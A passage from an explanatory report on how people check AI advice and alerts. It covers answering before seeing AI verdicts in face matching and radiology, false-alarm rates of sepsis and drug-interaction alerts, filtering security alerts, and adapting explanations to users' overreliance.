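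Participants saw these questions after they had read and rated the AI's draft, rather than answering before they saw it, so the draft could have anchored their judgement. A question could prompt them to reconsider, but they could no longer give an answer independent of the draft.

### Answering first in face matching

In *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching*, Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (2026) tested several ways of delaying AI advice. They recruited people living in Germany online, without selecting them for expertise, and asked them to decide whether the two photographs in each pair showed the same man. A face-recognition program correctly judged 92.5 per cent of the pairs. In each of three experiments, the researchers compared a delayed version of the advice with one that appeared alongside the photographs.

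In the first experiment, 80 people could press a key to see the program's verdict. They did so for 26.5 per cent of the pairs, presumably when they were unsure, and then followed it more often than when it appeared automatically. When they didn't ask, they avoided some of the program's mistakes but also missed good advice. Their overall accuracy was about the same whether the verdict appeared on request or automatically.

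Another 77 people always saw the verdict but had to ask for a score showing how similar the program judged the faces to be. They asked for only 12.6 per cent of the pairs, apparently when they doubted the verdict. When they did ask, they followed the verdict less often than when the score appeared automatically, and made more mistakes when the verdict was right. Depending on the design, people can therefore ask for more information because they don't know the answer or because they doubt the AI's answer.

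The experiment with 86 people came closest to requiring a judgement. In one part, they gave their own answer first and saw the program's verdict only if it contradicted them. They could then change their answer, and the instructions warned them that the program might be the one in error. The published percentages work out as follows for every 1,000 pairs:

| Type of mistake | Verdict visible from the start | Own answer first, verdict shown only if it differs |
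|---|---|---|
| Made the same mistake as the program and never saw its verdict | – | 19 |
| Accepted a wrong verdict after seeing it | 21 | 9 |
| Rejected a correct verdict | 56 | 40 |
| All mistakes | 77 | 68 |

The difference in total mistakes was not statistically significant. People who answered first rejected fewer correct verdicts, but they did worse when the program was wrong, which is when cognitive forcing is supposed to help. They ended with the wrong answer for about 38 per cent of the pairs it got wrong, compared with 28 per cent when the verdict was visible from the start.

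One reason is that a person and the program don't disagree when they make the same mistake. People's first answers were wrong for 26 per cent of the face pairs that the program got wrong, but only 11 per cent of those it got right, so some faces are evidently hard for both. Kokje and colleagues note that if these shared mistakes are left out, people who answer first do better than people who see the advice immediately. But this removes the hardest cases only from the answer-first group, and people who saw the verdict immediately probably struggled with many of the same faces.

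When the program wrongly contradicted people who had started with the right answer, they switched to its answer 16 per cent of the time. In Spillner and colleagues' study of student records, where everyone answered first, people did so 34 per cent of the time. Having their own answer gives people some protection against wrong advice, but many still abandon it.

The benefit came when the program correctly contradicted people, who then corrected 59 per cent of their mistakes. The researchers measured accuracy and confidence but not the extra work this took. Their figures imply that people had to decide again on about 154 of every 1,000 pairs.

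Kokje and colleagues conclude that no single design suits every situation. They suggest delaying the program's advice where the stakes are high, as in passport control or health care, and showing it immediately where speed matters more. The second suggestion is sensible, but their results give little support for delaying advice. None of the three delayed designs, taken as a whole, significantly reduced mistakes when the program was wrong. However, the program gave only three wrong verdicts in every 40 pairs, so the experiments could have missed a moderate benefit.

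### Will the step become routine?

None of these three studies tested professionals doing their own jobs, and none followed people beyond a single session, so they can't show whether any benefit lasts. Participants either judged about a dozen meals with each design or reviewed five pieces of writing. In Anthropic's test of approval prompts, people caught far fewer dangerous commands late in a session than early in it. A forcing step that works for a dozen meals might likewise become less effective over a month of alerts.

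A required judgement can become as automatic as a click. Suppose 95 of every 100 fall alerts in a care home are false, and the software asks staff to record whether the resident has fallen before it shows the AI's evidence. A tired nurse who always enters "no fall" will be right 95 times out of 100 without looking at anyone, and the log will misleadingly show 100 independent judgements. Whether the five residents who did fall get help will depend on what she does when the AI disagrees with her. If the form offers "can't tell", she may choose that every time to reach the AI's answer sooner. Typing a reason for overriding a drug alert can become automatic in the same way.

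People might also put little effort into a first answer that they can change without penalty. Participants in the experiments had some reason to try, because the meal experiment offered a small bonus to the best performer in each batch and the face-matching experiments gave a bonus to the top 10 per cent. People at work may have less reason, because a colleague or the AI will often supply the answer a few seconds later.

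Professionals may be more willing than consumers to accept the extra effort. In Communications of the ACM's *Accepting AI's Suggestions Is Harder When You Think*, Giuseppe Riva, a psychologist at the Catholic University of Milan, expects people in medicine and law to tolerate such steps but says that consumers usually abandon software that makes them think hard. This is an expert's opinion, not the result of a field test. The survey of programmers by Wu and colleagues gives some reason for doubt, because those who worked on safety-critical systems reported checking most kinds of action less closely than others did.

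Expertise could also change the results in either direction. A radiologist's first answer is more likely to be right than an untrained person's guess about a face, so there is more to gain from protecting it from wrong AI advice. But *Communications of the ACM* also cites research led by Susanne Gaube, who also worked on the face-matching study, which found that highly experienced users could distrust AI advice too much. Such users may be even less inclined to accept a correction if they have already committed to an answer.

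To test this, a hospital could randomly assign radiologists to see AI findings either immediately or only after recording their own, for several months. It would need to count the AI errors they missed separately from the correct advice they rejected, and compare the first week with the last. In a short trial that counted only how often radiologists disagreed with the AI, stubbornness could look like better checking.

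### An X-ray screen that hides the AI's answer

Suppose a hospital uses AI to look for collapsed lungs on chest X-rays, and a radiologist also reads every X-ray. The radiologist first sees the image without the AI's marks, next to the patient's age and symptoms. The software prompts her to record whether there is a collapsed lung on the left, the right or neither side, and to mark the place. It saves her answer and only then shows the AI's. If the two differ, it displays both marks on the same image and prompts her to look again.

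This is a good use of cognitive forcing because the X-ray is independent evidence, and recording an answer adds only a few seconds since the radiologist has to examine the X-ray anyway. Asking for the location is more useful than asking for a yes or no. If the radiologist and the AI both report a collapsed lung but mark different sides, the software can show that they disagree.

Suppose she marks the left side and the AI reports nothing. She may be right, so the screen should not present the AI's answer as a correction. It could instead enlarge the area she marked and prompt her to confirm or withdraw her finding. The hospital should keep both her first and final answers so that it can later measure how often she changed a correct answer to match the AI's.

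The design offers much less protection when the radiologist and the AI miss the same problem, because the screen then shows that they agree. For example, an AI might miss 10 of 100 patients with collapsed lungs. If the radiologist also misses 10 per cent and her mistakes are unrelated to the AI's, they will both miss about one patient. But if she misses a quarter of the cases that the AI misses, roughly as people did with faces, they will both miss two or three.

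### When the alert has already given the answer

The same screen fails if the hospital also uses the AI to move X-rays with suspected collapsed lungs to the top of the list. The radiologist will soon learn that an X-ray at the top probably shows one, so she can guess the AI's result even when its mark is hidden. Moving these patients up may still be more valuable than getting an independent first opinion, because some of them need treatment quickly. The hospital could keep some of both benefits by mixing their X-rays with others that are urgent for different reasons, without labelling which ones the AI flagged.

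With school gun alerts, it is even harder to have people judge before they know the AI's answer. Omnilert's monitoring staff see an image because the software has flagged a possible gun, so hiding the highlighted box and the confidence score would not conceal its answer. The company could mix in ordinary images, but if half of the images were ordinary, staff would have twice as many to examine and might take longer to reach one showing a real gun. Approval prompts have a similar problem, because a coding agent's request to delete a folder reveals what it proposes to do.

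Designers can still ask reviewers for a fact that the alert doesn't contain. The question "Is this a gun?" reveals what the software detected, but answering "What is the student holding, and in which hand?" at least requires looking at the picture. When rapid breathing triggers an alert that a hospital patient is getting worse, the software could prompt the nurse to count the patient's breaths before it shows the recorded rate. If a loose sensor caused the alarm, the two numbers should differ. Counting takes up to a minute, though, so a nurse can do it for a few alerts in a shift but not for fifty.

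## Do fewer false alarms get each alert a better check?

If the software raised fewer alerts, a nurse who has time to count a patient's breaths for a few alerts in a shift, but not for fifty, could check every one. Many alert systems are wrong far more often than they are right, so there are many false alarms to cut. But the software can't identify which of its alerts are false, and most ways of removing false alerts also remove some true ones. People will then find fewer real problems unless they check the remaining alerts better than before, and there is little evidence that they do.

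### Where a low PPV comes from

An alert system's PPV depends on three numbers. *Sensitivity* is the share of ill patients for whom the software raises an alert. *Specificity* is the share of well patients for whom it raises none. *Prevalence* is the share of all patients who are ill. True alerts come from the ill patients and false alerts from the well ones, so:

PPV = (prevalence × sensitivity) ÷ [prevalence × sensitivity + (1 − prevalence) × (1 − specificity)]

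Suppose a hospital screens 10,000 patients, and 2 per cent of them (200) have a dangerous infection. Software with 80 per cent sensitivity and 90 per cent specificity raises alerts for 160 of the 200 ill patients and for 980 of the 9,800 well ones. Only 160 of the 1,140 alerts are correct, a PPV of 14 per cent. Most alerts are false because there are 49 well patients for every ill one, so wrongly flagging 10 per cent of the well patients produces more alerts than correctly flagging 80 per cent of the ill ones.

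Software of this kind usually calculates a risk score and raises an alert when the score passes a threshold. If the hospital raises the threshold, sensitivity might fall to 65 per cent and specificity rise to 97 per cent:

| | Original threshold | Stricter threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Ill patients with an alert | 160 | 130 |
| Ill patients without an alert | 40 | 70 |
| False alerts | 980 | 294 |
| All alerts | 1,140 | 424 |
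| PPV | 14% | 31% |

The stricter threshold removes 716 alerts, 30 of which were true. Staff who checked all 716 would have found one ill patient for every 24 alerts.

### How much better the checks have to be

If staff properly check the same share of alerts at both thresholds, they find fewer ill patients at the stricter one. To find more, they have to check a share more than 1.23 times as large (160 ÷ 130). Staff who used to check half of the alerts would have to check more than about 62 per cent. Staff who already checked more than 81 per cent (130 ÷ 160) would find fewer ill patients even if they now checked every alert.

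The stricter threshold looks much better when time is short. Suppose the staff can properly check 400 alerts and pick them at random. With the original threshold they check 35 per cent of the alerts and find 56 ill patients. With the stricter one they check 94 per cent and find about 123.

However, the software could sort all 1,140 alerts by score instead of leaving staff to pick at random. Staff working down from the top would reach the same 424 alerts first, and could carry on if they had time. A security team that works through a queue can therefore get most of the benefit of a stricter threshold without discarding any alerts. A ranked list is less useful on a ward, where each alert interrupts someone.

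These calculations also assume that people spend the time they save on the remaining alerts. They might reasonably spend it on other patients.

### Two counts of the same sepsis alerts

The invented example is close to how a real system performed. Epic Systems, a medical records software company, supplies hospitals with a model that estimates each patient's risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection that damages the organs. The first version performed poorly in an independent validation, with a sensitivity of 33 per cent and a PPV of 12 per cent, according to a review by Hadweh, Niset and colleagues (2025), *Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence in Intensive Care Medicine*. Epic released a second version in 2022.

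The preprint *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) tested the second version on 31,951 stays at three Boston-area hospitals. Clinicians could not see the model's scores, so they could not change the outcome by acting on them. Sepsis developed in 1,049 of the stays (3.3 per cent). At the threshold Epic recommends for a first evaluation, the model had a sensitivity of 62 per cent and a specificity of 87.6 per cent. It correctly flagged 650 stays and wrongly flagged about 3,830, which gives a PPV of 14.5 per cent, or about six false alerts for each true one.

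That count treats each stay as a single case, but the model produces a new score every 15 minutes, so the researchers also looked at each patient once an hour, starting two hours after admission. They took the highest score from the previous two hours and checked whether sepsis began within the next eight. By this count the PPV was about 4 per cent, or 24 false alerts for each true one.

The gap arises partly because the hourly count includes the same patient repeatedly. A patient whose score stays high for ten hours without developing sepsis adds one false alert to the count by stay and about ten to the hourly count. If a patient has a high score on Monday and develops sepsis on Wednesday, the hourly count treats Monday's score as false. The count by stay ignores it, because for patients with sepsis the researchers used only the scores from the eight hours before it began. Prevalence, and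 therefore PPV, is also lower in the hourly count because sepsis is much less likely to begin in any given eight hours than at some point in a stay, especially since 72 per cent of cases began within 12 hours of arrival.

A larger, peer-reviewed study shows how much the time limit matters. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, examined 227,091 patient visits at four US health systems, each of which had tuned the model to its own patients. The researchers set each system's threshold so that the model caught 60 per cent of sepsis cases, then calculated the PPV in several ways:

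| Health system | Each visit counted once | Every score, sepsis within 4 hours | Every score, sepsis within 12 hours | Every score, sepsis later in the stay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 13% | 2% | 3% | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 26% | 2% | 4% | 26% |
| Emory Healthcare | 25% | 4% | 5% | 14% |
| MetroHealth | 20% | 2% | 5% | 24% |

In three of the four systems, counting every score barely changed the PPV or even raised it if sepsis could develop at any later point in the stay. The PPV fell sharply when sepsis had to develop within a few hours. A nurse deciding whether to leave another patient to respond needs to know the risk over the next few hours, so a vendor's PPV for whole stays can make the alerts look far more urgent than they are.

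Neither count shows how many alerts the nurse would receive, because hospitals often silence repeats. Both studies still leave little doubt that most of the model's alerts are false, though Wong and colleagues found the second version more accurate than the first at every site. Epic reports that 731 hospitals were using it by August 2025.

### Do people respond when the alerts improve?

In January 2014, Johns Hopkins Bayview Medical Center in Baltimore stopped warning prescribers about drug interactions of intermediate severity and kept only the severe ones. *The Effect of Eliminating Intermediate Severity Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts* (2019) compares the five months before the change with the five months after it. Prescribers could override an alert or accept it by clicking "Erase Order". Many orders triggered several alerts at once, so the researchers also analysed orders with a single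 alert, where they could tell which warning the prescriber was answering:

| Result | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Medication orders with at least one alert | 25.6% | 16.0% |
| Orders with alerts that prescribers erased | 5.3% | 7.4% |
| Single interaction alerts | 19,217 | 4,461 |
| Single interaction alerts accepted | 398 (2.1%) | 175 (3.9%) |
| Single duplicate-drug alerts accepted | 7.7% | 7.7% |
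| Single allergy alerts accepted | 21.4% | 17.9% |

The acceptance rate for interaction alerts nearly doubled, but this could have happened without anyone changing their behaviour. If prescribers had always accepted 3.9 per cent of severe alerts and 1.5 per cent of intermediate ones, the combined rate across about 4,500 severe and 14,800 intermediate alerts would have been 2.1 per cent, as the hospital recorded. Removing the intermediate alerts would then have raised the rate to 3.9 per cent. The researchers couldn't separate the two kinds of alert in the earlier period, and they acknowledge that the acceptance rate for severe alerts alone might not have changed.

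The alerts that the hospital did not change are a better test. If fewer interruptions had made prescribers more attentive, they should have accepted allergy and duplicate-drug alerts more often. Acceptance of duplicate-drug alerts did not change, and acceptance of allergy alerts fell. This comparison is also imperfect, because some orders that had triggered both an interaction alert and an allergy alert now triggered only the allergy alert, so the later group contained different orders.

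Prescribers also erased fewer orders in total, down from about 3,300 to about 2,900. It is unclear whether patients were worse off as a result, because the study did not assess whether each response was right or what happened to the patients.

A fairer test might need to cut alerts much further, because prescribers had little reason to start reading pop-ups that were still mostly pointless. After the change, one order in six still triggered an alert, mostly because the patient already had a prescription for the same drug or had taken it in the past day. The software made no exception for drugs that doctors commonly reorder more than once a day.

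Other research is mixed. The Johns Hopkins paper cites two studies in which acceptance did not change after hospitals cut alerts, and two that found no link between the number of alerts and how often people accept them. But *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns* (Alruwaili, Ugwu and Ugwu, 2026) lists a British study in which people overrode more alerts when they received more.

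### Who receives the alert

Changing who receives an alert may matter more than cutting the number of alerts. *Medication safety alert fatigue may be reduced via interaction design* (Hussain, Reynolds and Zheng, 2019) reviewed 39 studies of drug-safety alerts. In the 22 studies that checked patients' records for a changed prescription, prescribers followed 39 per cent of the alerts that interrupted them with a pop-up and 62 per cent of the advice that reached them in other ways. Marking alerts by level of risk, offering shortcuts to correct an order and demanding a reason for an override did not appear to help. The only change that did was sending the alert to a pharmacist, who then advised the prescriber.

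Hussain and colleagues suggest that pharmacists filter out irrelevant warnings and deliver the rest more politely than a pop-up does. If so, a person checks each alert before the doctor sees it, which is the kind of improvement that cutting false alarms is meant to produce. But only four of the studies sent alerts to pharmacists, and the researchers judged this feature by looking at a plot, not by running a separate statistical test. These alerts also covered topics such as antibiotic choice and doses for patients with kidney disease, and doctors may be more willing to take advice on these than on drug interactions.

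The percentages in the review aren't comparable with those from Johns Hopkins because researchers measure acceptance differently. Some count clicks inside the alert, while others search the patient's record for a later change. Three studies did both, and the record search produced acceptance rates about twice as high on average. In one, the rate was 18 per cent by clicks and 47 per cent by records. A record search may count a doctor who dismisses a warning and lowers the dose an hour later, even though the doctor might have lowered it without the alert.

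Neither method measures whether people check alerts, and a stated plan to check is weak evidence that they do. Hussain and colleagues cite a study in which doctors overrode alerts by saying they would monitor the patient. The researchers found signs of monitoring in only 36 per cent of those cases.

### A sepsis system that people answered

Clinicians responded far more often to the Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS), a sepsis system developed at Johns Hopkins. *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption* (Henry, Kornfield and colleagues, 2022) reports that TREWS raised 31,591 alerts over two years at five hospitals. Clinicians entered an evaluation for 89 per cent of them, and did so within three hours for 73 per cent. According to the same paper, people respond to between 6 and 45 per cent of alerts from most systems.

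Clinicians confirmed sepsis in 38 per cent of the TREWS alerts they evaluated. This figure rests on the judgement of people who had just seen the alert, so it is not strictly a PPV, but it suggests that TREWS was right more often than Epic's model. TREWS takes account of other illnesses that can look like sepsis. The developers also set it to alert only after a sign of organ damage, because clinicians wanted something they could see for themselves at the bedside.

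Delaying an alert gives up some early warning, but it means the clinician has independent evidence when the alert arrives. An alert may correctly predict that a patient who looks well will have sepsis tomorrow, but a nurse who checks the patient will find nothing wrong and may trust the next alert less. The best time for an alert that people need to check may therefore be later than when the software can first predict the illness.

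The high response can't be attributed to accuracy alone, because the hospitals also trained their staff, let them ask for changes to the alert's sensitivity and had senior colleagues endorse the system. One of the researchers was affiliated with Bayesian Health, the system's vendor. An entry on the evaluation page also doesn't prove that anyone examined the patient.

### Did the quick response save lives?

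The best-known result about TREWS comes from a study of 6,877 patients with sepsis at five hospitals, summarised in *Systems Bioengineering of Septic Shock Metabolism*. After adjustment for differences between the groups, mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower (95 per cent confidence interval 1.7 to 5.1) among patients whose alert a clinician confirmed within three hours than among those whose alert nobody confirmed in that time.

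Hadweh and colleagues write that mortality "was reduced" when clinicians acted on alerts within three hours, which implies that the response caused the difference. It may have, because early antibiotics can save lives in sepsis, but nobody randomly assigned clinicians to respond quickly or slowly. In a letter to an emergency medicine journal, *From AUC to Action*, Kshatri (2026) warns that clinicians may confirm alerts faster when a patient's condition already points clearly to a treatable problem.

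Suppose one patient arrives with a fever, low blood pressure and an obviously infected wound. The doctor confirms sepsis in ten minutes and knows what to prescribe. Another has heart failure, no fever and a confusing set of test results, so the doctor hesitates. The second patient may be more likely to die however the doctor responds to the alert. A short-staffed ward could produce the same pattern, because its staff would be slow to confirm alerts and to do everything else. Statistical adjustment can account for such differences only if they are in the records.

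The comparison also measured whether alerts were promptly confirmed, which is different from whether patients were carefully checked. All of these patients had sepsis, so a doctor who promptly examined one of them but wrongly dismissed the alert would have put that patient in the group without a prompt confirmation. The group with prompt confirmations could include patients whose alerts someone had confirmed without looking. The result therefore can't show that better verification saves lives, even if faster treatment does.

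Evidence on sepsis alerts in general has a similar weakness. *Sepsis Alert Systems, Mortality, and Adherence in Emergency Departments*, a meta-analysis, combined 18 studies that reported deaths and found that the risk of death was 19 per cent lower where emergency departments used alerts. Kshatri notes that the studies differed in design and that hospitals often introduced other improvements along with the alert, which might explain part of the lower risk.

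A trial in Thailand provides firmer evidence about speed, because researchers randomly assigned groups of patients to care with or without a machine-learning alert. According to *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention*, 68 per cent of sepsis patients in the alert group received antibiotics within an hour of arriving, compared with about 60 per cent in the other group. So an alert can speed up treatment, but the trial did not address whether fewer false alerts would speed it up further.

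### What people learn from silence

Psychologists who study automated warnings distinguish two kinds of trust. *Compliance* means acting when an alert sounds, and *reliance* means carrying on without checking when the system is silent. In laboratory experiments, people typically monitor a simulated machine while doing another task, and researchers vary the warning system's errors. False alarms mainly reduce compliance, so people respond to alerts more slowly or not at all. Misses mainly reduce reliance, so people check the machine's readings themselves more often. The two are not fully independent, because many false alarms can also reduce reliance.

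By this account, a stricter threshold should make staff readier to act on an alert and less willing to assume that a patient without one is well. Both changes would be sensible. In the invented hospital, the stricter threshold leaves 70 ill patients without an alert, up from 40.

But people can't react to misses they don't discover. An experimenter can make every miss obvious within seconds. On a ward, a patient may get worse over a whole night, and the nurse who finds him may not know that the software was supposed to warn her. Staff could easily learn from experience that the new alerts are usually right without learning that the absence of an alert has become less reliable. A hospital that raises its alert threshold should therefore tell staff how many cases the software now misses.

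### Ways to cut alerts, and what each can hide

Raising the alert threshold is the simplest way to reduce false alarms, but the same threshold can be strict for some patients and lax for others. In Tuttle and colleagues' study, the PPV was higher for patients under 34 (22.9 per cent) than for those over 69 (13.7 per cent), yet the model caught only 35 per cent of sepsis cases in the younger group, compared with 67 per cent in the older group. PPV alone would therefore make the model look better for young patients. Thresholds don't transfer well between hospitals either. Wong and colleagues needed a score of 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory to catch 60 per cent of cases at each, so a hospital like Michigan that copied Emory's setting would miss many more.

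Software can also use *patient context* to hold back alerts that don't apply. As *On the alert* points out, a warning that two drugs together may cause heavy sedation makes sense in a family doctor's office but not in an operating theatre, where the patient is meant to be unconscious. *Evaluation of sepsis CDS tool knowledge and utilization among graduate medical trainees* (Hijjawi and Ssentongo, 2026) surveyed trainee doctors at a Pennsylvania hospital. Among the 67 respondents who did not find the hospital's sepsis tools fully helpful, 75 per cent complained of alerts for patients who did not have sepsis, and 69 per cent of alerts for patients already being treated for it. Only 14 per cent of the trainees invited took part, and annoyed trainees may have been more likely to respond.

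An alert for a patient already on treatment is true, so it raises the PPV, but it gives the doctor no new information. Suppressing it can still be dangerous, because "already on treatment" may be out of date or wrong, for example if the patient is taking an antibiotic that doesn't work against this infection. Computer security has the same problem. The Hacker News, a security news site, describes a 2026 report by Intezer, which sells AI software for investigating security alerts. Intezer scanned the memory of computers behind 82,000 alerts and found 2,600 active infections. In 51 per cent of these, the customer's existing security software had already marked the threat as dealt with, so a rule that hid such alerts would have hidden those infections.

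*Grouping duplicates* means showing one alert where the software would otherwise repeat it. Tuttle and colleagues simulated a rule that silenced a patient's alerts for eight hours after each one. In the hourly count, silencing lowered the AUC from 0.62 to 0.53, where 1 means the scores separate patients with and without sepsis perfectly and 0.5 means they do no better than chance. The researchers think that patients who later develop sepsis often trigger early false alerts, which then silence alerts at the critical time. The AUC doesn't show how many patients this would affect. A safer rule might let a new alert through if the score rises sharply or a new symptom appears during the silent period.

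Another method is *routing by role*, which sends each alert to the person best placed to deal with it. Khan and Schnipper (2026), in *Qualitative Study of Inpatient Hospital Medicine Interruptive Alerts and Clinical Decision Support*, interviewed 22 people who receive, design or manage alerts at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston. One clinician complained about having to respond to an alert when a patient with a central line, a tube into a large vein, had no order for antiseptic wipes. A nurse could order them. Routing doesn't reduce the total number of false alerts. Doctors see fewer of them, but the pharmacists or nurses who take over may tire of them too, and if they wrongly dismiss a true alert, the doctor may never hear of it. A hospital that counts only doctors' alerts will see an improvement even if these problems occur.

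### A second model as a filter

Finally, a second model can examine each alert before a person sees it. The classifier that Anthropic uses in place of most approval prompts is one such filter. Suppose a second model in the invented hospital passes on 90 per cent of the true alerts and 30 per cent of the false ones. Staff would receive 294 false alerts, the same number as with the stricter threshold, and 144 true ones, which would identify 14 more ill patients. To do this, the second model needs information the first one lacked, such as the doctor's written notes. If both use the same blood tests, they will probably be wrong about many of the same patients.

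Intezer, a vendor with a commercial interest in the results, claims that its AI investigated 25 million alerts from its customers, passed fewer than 2 per cent to human analysts and reached the right verdict 98 per cent of the time. It also claims that nearly 1 per cent of confirmed incidents began as alerts labelled low-severity or informational, which many security teams never open.

The article turns the 1 per cent into "roughly 54 real threats annually" for an average organisation with 450,000 alerts a year, but 1 per cent of 450,000 is 4,500. The figure of 54 would be right if the organisation had about 5,400 confirmed incidents a year, which the article does not state. In that case only 1.2 per cent of alerts would be real, and a program that dismissed every alert as harmless would be right 98.8 per cent of the time. Buyers can therefore learn very little from an accuracy of 98 per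 cent about how many attacks a filter misses, and should ask for its sensitivity instead.

The same figures help explain why people ignore low-severity alerts. According to the article, about 60 per cent of alerts go unreviewed, which would be 270,000 a year. If the 54 threats are among them, an analyst would have to open 5,000 alerts, on average, to find one. No security team could keep that up, so the practical choice is between using a filter that finds some of these threats and ignoring all low-severity alerts.

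### Finding out what was lost

The people who decide how many alerts to send often have reasons to send too many. A member of an alert oversight group at Brigham and Women's told Khan and Schnipper that the balance tips towards the view that "over alerting is better than under alerting". Another described the fear that without a pop-up someone would miss a problem, and the hospital would face a patient safety event or a citation from its accrediting body. People can point to the hospital's decision if a patient comes to harm after it switches off an alert, whereas a tired doctor who clicks past a true alert because the previous thirty were false is likely to get the blame.

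Cutting alerts would be easier to defend with better information about missed cases. Brigham and Women's already runs new alerts silently for up to a month before staff see them. A hospital could test a stricter threshold in a similar way, by leaving the old alerts on and recording which ones the new setting would have removed. Once it knows which patients developed sepsis, it can count how many of those alerts were true.

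Security teams can't do this so easily, because an attack that nobody investigates may never be discovered. They have to open a random sample of the alerts that the filter removed. The rarer real threats are, the larger the sample must be. In the invented hospital, 30 of the 716 removed alerts were true, so a sample of 100 would contain about four. If only one removed alert in 5,000 is a real attack, a sample of 100 has a 98 per cent chance of containing none. A team that found none could conclude only that fewer than about 3 per cent of the removed alerts were real. With 270,000 removed alerts, that could still mean about 8,000 attacks.

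## Should an explanation change with the user and the time available?

Hospital staff who receive AI alerts differ in what they know and how much time they have. A nurse who has looked after a patient all day may only need to know which reading has changed, while a doctor from another ward may need the patient's history. Software could adapt each alert to the person and the time available. Experiments suggest that this can save time, but there is much less evidence that it helps people notice when the AI is wrong.

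### What software can adapt, and to what

Designers can vary an alert's detail, from a single line to a full report, and its form, for example by graphing a patient's blood pressure instead of describing it. They can also choose whether to show the AI's advice before or after the user answers, and whether to show any help at all. More help is not always safer. *Neither Replacement nor Panacea* (2026) cites research that links more elaborate explanations with stronger overreliance.

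To adapt an alert, the software needs some sign of what the user needs, and each available sign can mislead:

| Signal | How software might estimate it | How the estimate can be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Expertise | Job title, training or years of experience | A senior doctor may know nothing about this patient |
| Role | The user's login | A nurse may be covering for a colleague with other duties |
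| Time left | The number of alerts waiting, or how soon someone must act | A short queue on the screen doesn't mean a quiet ward |
| Stakes | The harm if the user makes the wrong decision | An ordinary-looking file may be the only copy |
| Past reliance | How often the user has accepted wrong advice | The organisation may not know which advice was wrong |

A user's role affects what an alert should explain, as well as who should receive it. A nurse can repeat a low blood pressure reading, while a pharmacist can check whether a drug might have caused it, so the same alert could point each of them to a different fact. The stakes and the time available can also call for different amounts of evidence. If an alert reports a possible gun in a school, the very high stakes are a reason to show more evidence, but there is little time to read it.

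### Advice before or after the user's own answer

Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*, tested how a deadline changes the best time to show advice. Participants chose medicines for sick aliens by applying on-screen rules to each alien's symptoms. The AI recommended the best medicine about 60 per cent of the time, a less effective one 20 per cent of the time, and a wrong one 20 per cent of the time.

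The main experiment included 316 people, who each worked for 20 minutes. Some saw the AI's advice and explanation with the puzzle, while others answered first and could then change their answer. Some participants also saw two timers, one for the whole session and one for the recommended limit of 60 seconds per puzzle. They could go over the limit, but the numbers on the puzzle timer then turned red.

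| Condition | Average score | Time per puzzle | Followed the AI when its advice was not the best |
|---|---|---|---|
| No timers, advice first | 77% | 76 seconds | 41% |
| No timers, own answer first | 79% | 79 seconds | 36% |
| Timers, advice first | 74% | 41 seconds | 59% |
| Timers, own answer first | 76% | 55 seconds | 44% |

Without timers, the order made no significant difference to any of these results. With timers, people who saw the advice first were 14 seconds faster per puzzle but followed more bad advice. They scored about the same as people who answered first, partly because the AI was usually right and a less effective medicine still earned half marks.

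Whether the advice should come first therefore depends on how much harm a mistake does. At these average speeds, someone with timers would finish about 29 puzzles in 20 minutes if they saw the advice first, but only about 22 if they answered before seeing it. They would also follow the AI's inferior advice about seven times instead of four. The extra puzzles outweigh the extra mistakes in the game, but in a hospital, seeing seven more patients might not justify giving three more the wrong medicine.

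### Adapting to people who overrely

Swaroop and colleagues also split participants in half by how much they overrelied on the AI, meaning how often they followed it when its advice was not the best. People who overrelied more in the first ten minutes tended to do so in the last ten, and they generally answered faster. The half that overrelied less scored higher than both the AI alone and people with no AI, but the other half did not significantly outperform the AI in most conditions.

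Part of this gap comes from the comparison itself, because following bad advice lowers a person's score. To address this, the researchers classified people on the first half of the session and measured their scores in the second half. They found much the same pattern.

An exploratory analysis covered people who worked with timers and received a random mix of advice first, advice after their own answer, and no advice. On hard puzzles, those who overrelied more on the advice scored 55 per cent when it came first and 70 per cent when they answered first. The others scored about as well either way and were faster when the advice came first.

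The gain in accuracy comes from answering first, not from personalisation. If everyone had to answer first on hard puzzles, the people who overrely would gain just as much, so personalising the order would only save time for the others. Wrongly treating a careful person as someone who overrelies wastes some of their time, whereas the opposite mistake could lower accuracy on hard puzzles by 15 percentage points. When it is unclear whether someone overrelies, the software should therefore ask for their own answer first.

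These estimates are rough because each half of the mixed group with timers probably contained only about two dozen people. The researchers did not test software that adapted during the session, and a higher score does not directly show that people caught more AI errors. Personality questionnaires did not reliably predict who would rely too much on the AI, so an organisation would have to observe how staff respond to advice it knows is wrong. It could do this with seeded tests, but a hospital that relied on ordinary cases might wait a long time to learn which advice was bad.

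Adapting an explanation to people's behaviour can also change that behaviour. Without timers, people who saw the advice first only some of the time overrelied on it more than people who always saw it first. Similarly, an exploratory finding in *Personalising AI assistance based on overreliance rate* (Swaroop, Buçinca and colleagues, 2025) suggests that people learn to use AI help differently depending on what help they saw earlier. Testing two versions of a screen separately may therefore not predict how people behave when software switches between them.

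In experiments described in *Adjust for Trust* (2025), laypeople and doctors made better decisions when an AI system adapted its explanations to their current level of trust. Inappropriate reliance fell by up to 38 per cent, and accuracy improved by up to 20 per cent. Inappropriate reliance includes rejecting good advice as well as accepting bad advice, so the 38 per cent figure does not measure the reduction in missed AI errors alone. Both figures are maximums, so other comparisons showed smaller effects.

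Buçinca and Gajos used *reinforcement learning*, in which software learns from the results of its choices, to decide what help to give people. According to AlphaGalileo's *AI Recommendations*, a copy of Harvard's press release, people in both experiments made significantly more accurate decisions with help optimised for accuracy than with fixed support that gave them the answers. That fixed support is a fairly weak baseline, because showing people the answer immediately tends to encourage overreliance. To show that adaptation itself is worthwhile, an experiment would have to compare it with the best fixed design, such as making everyone answer hard cases before seeing the AI's answer.

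### Choosing the evidence for each security alert

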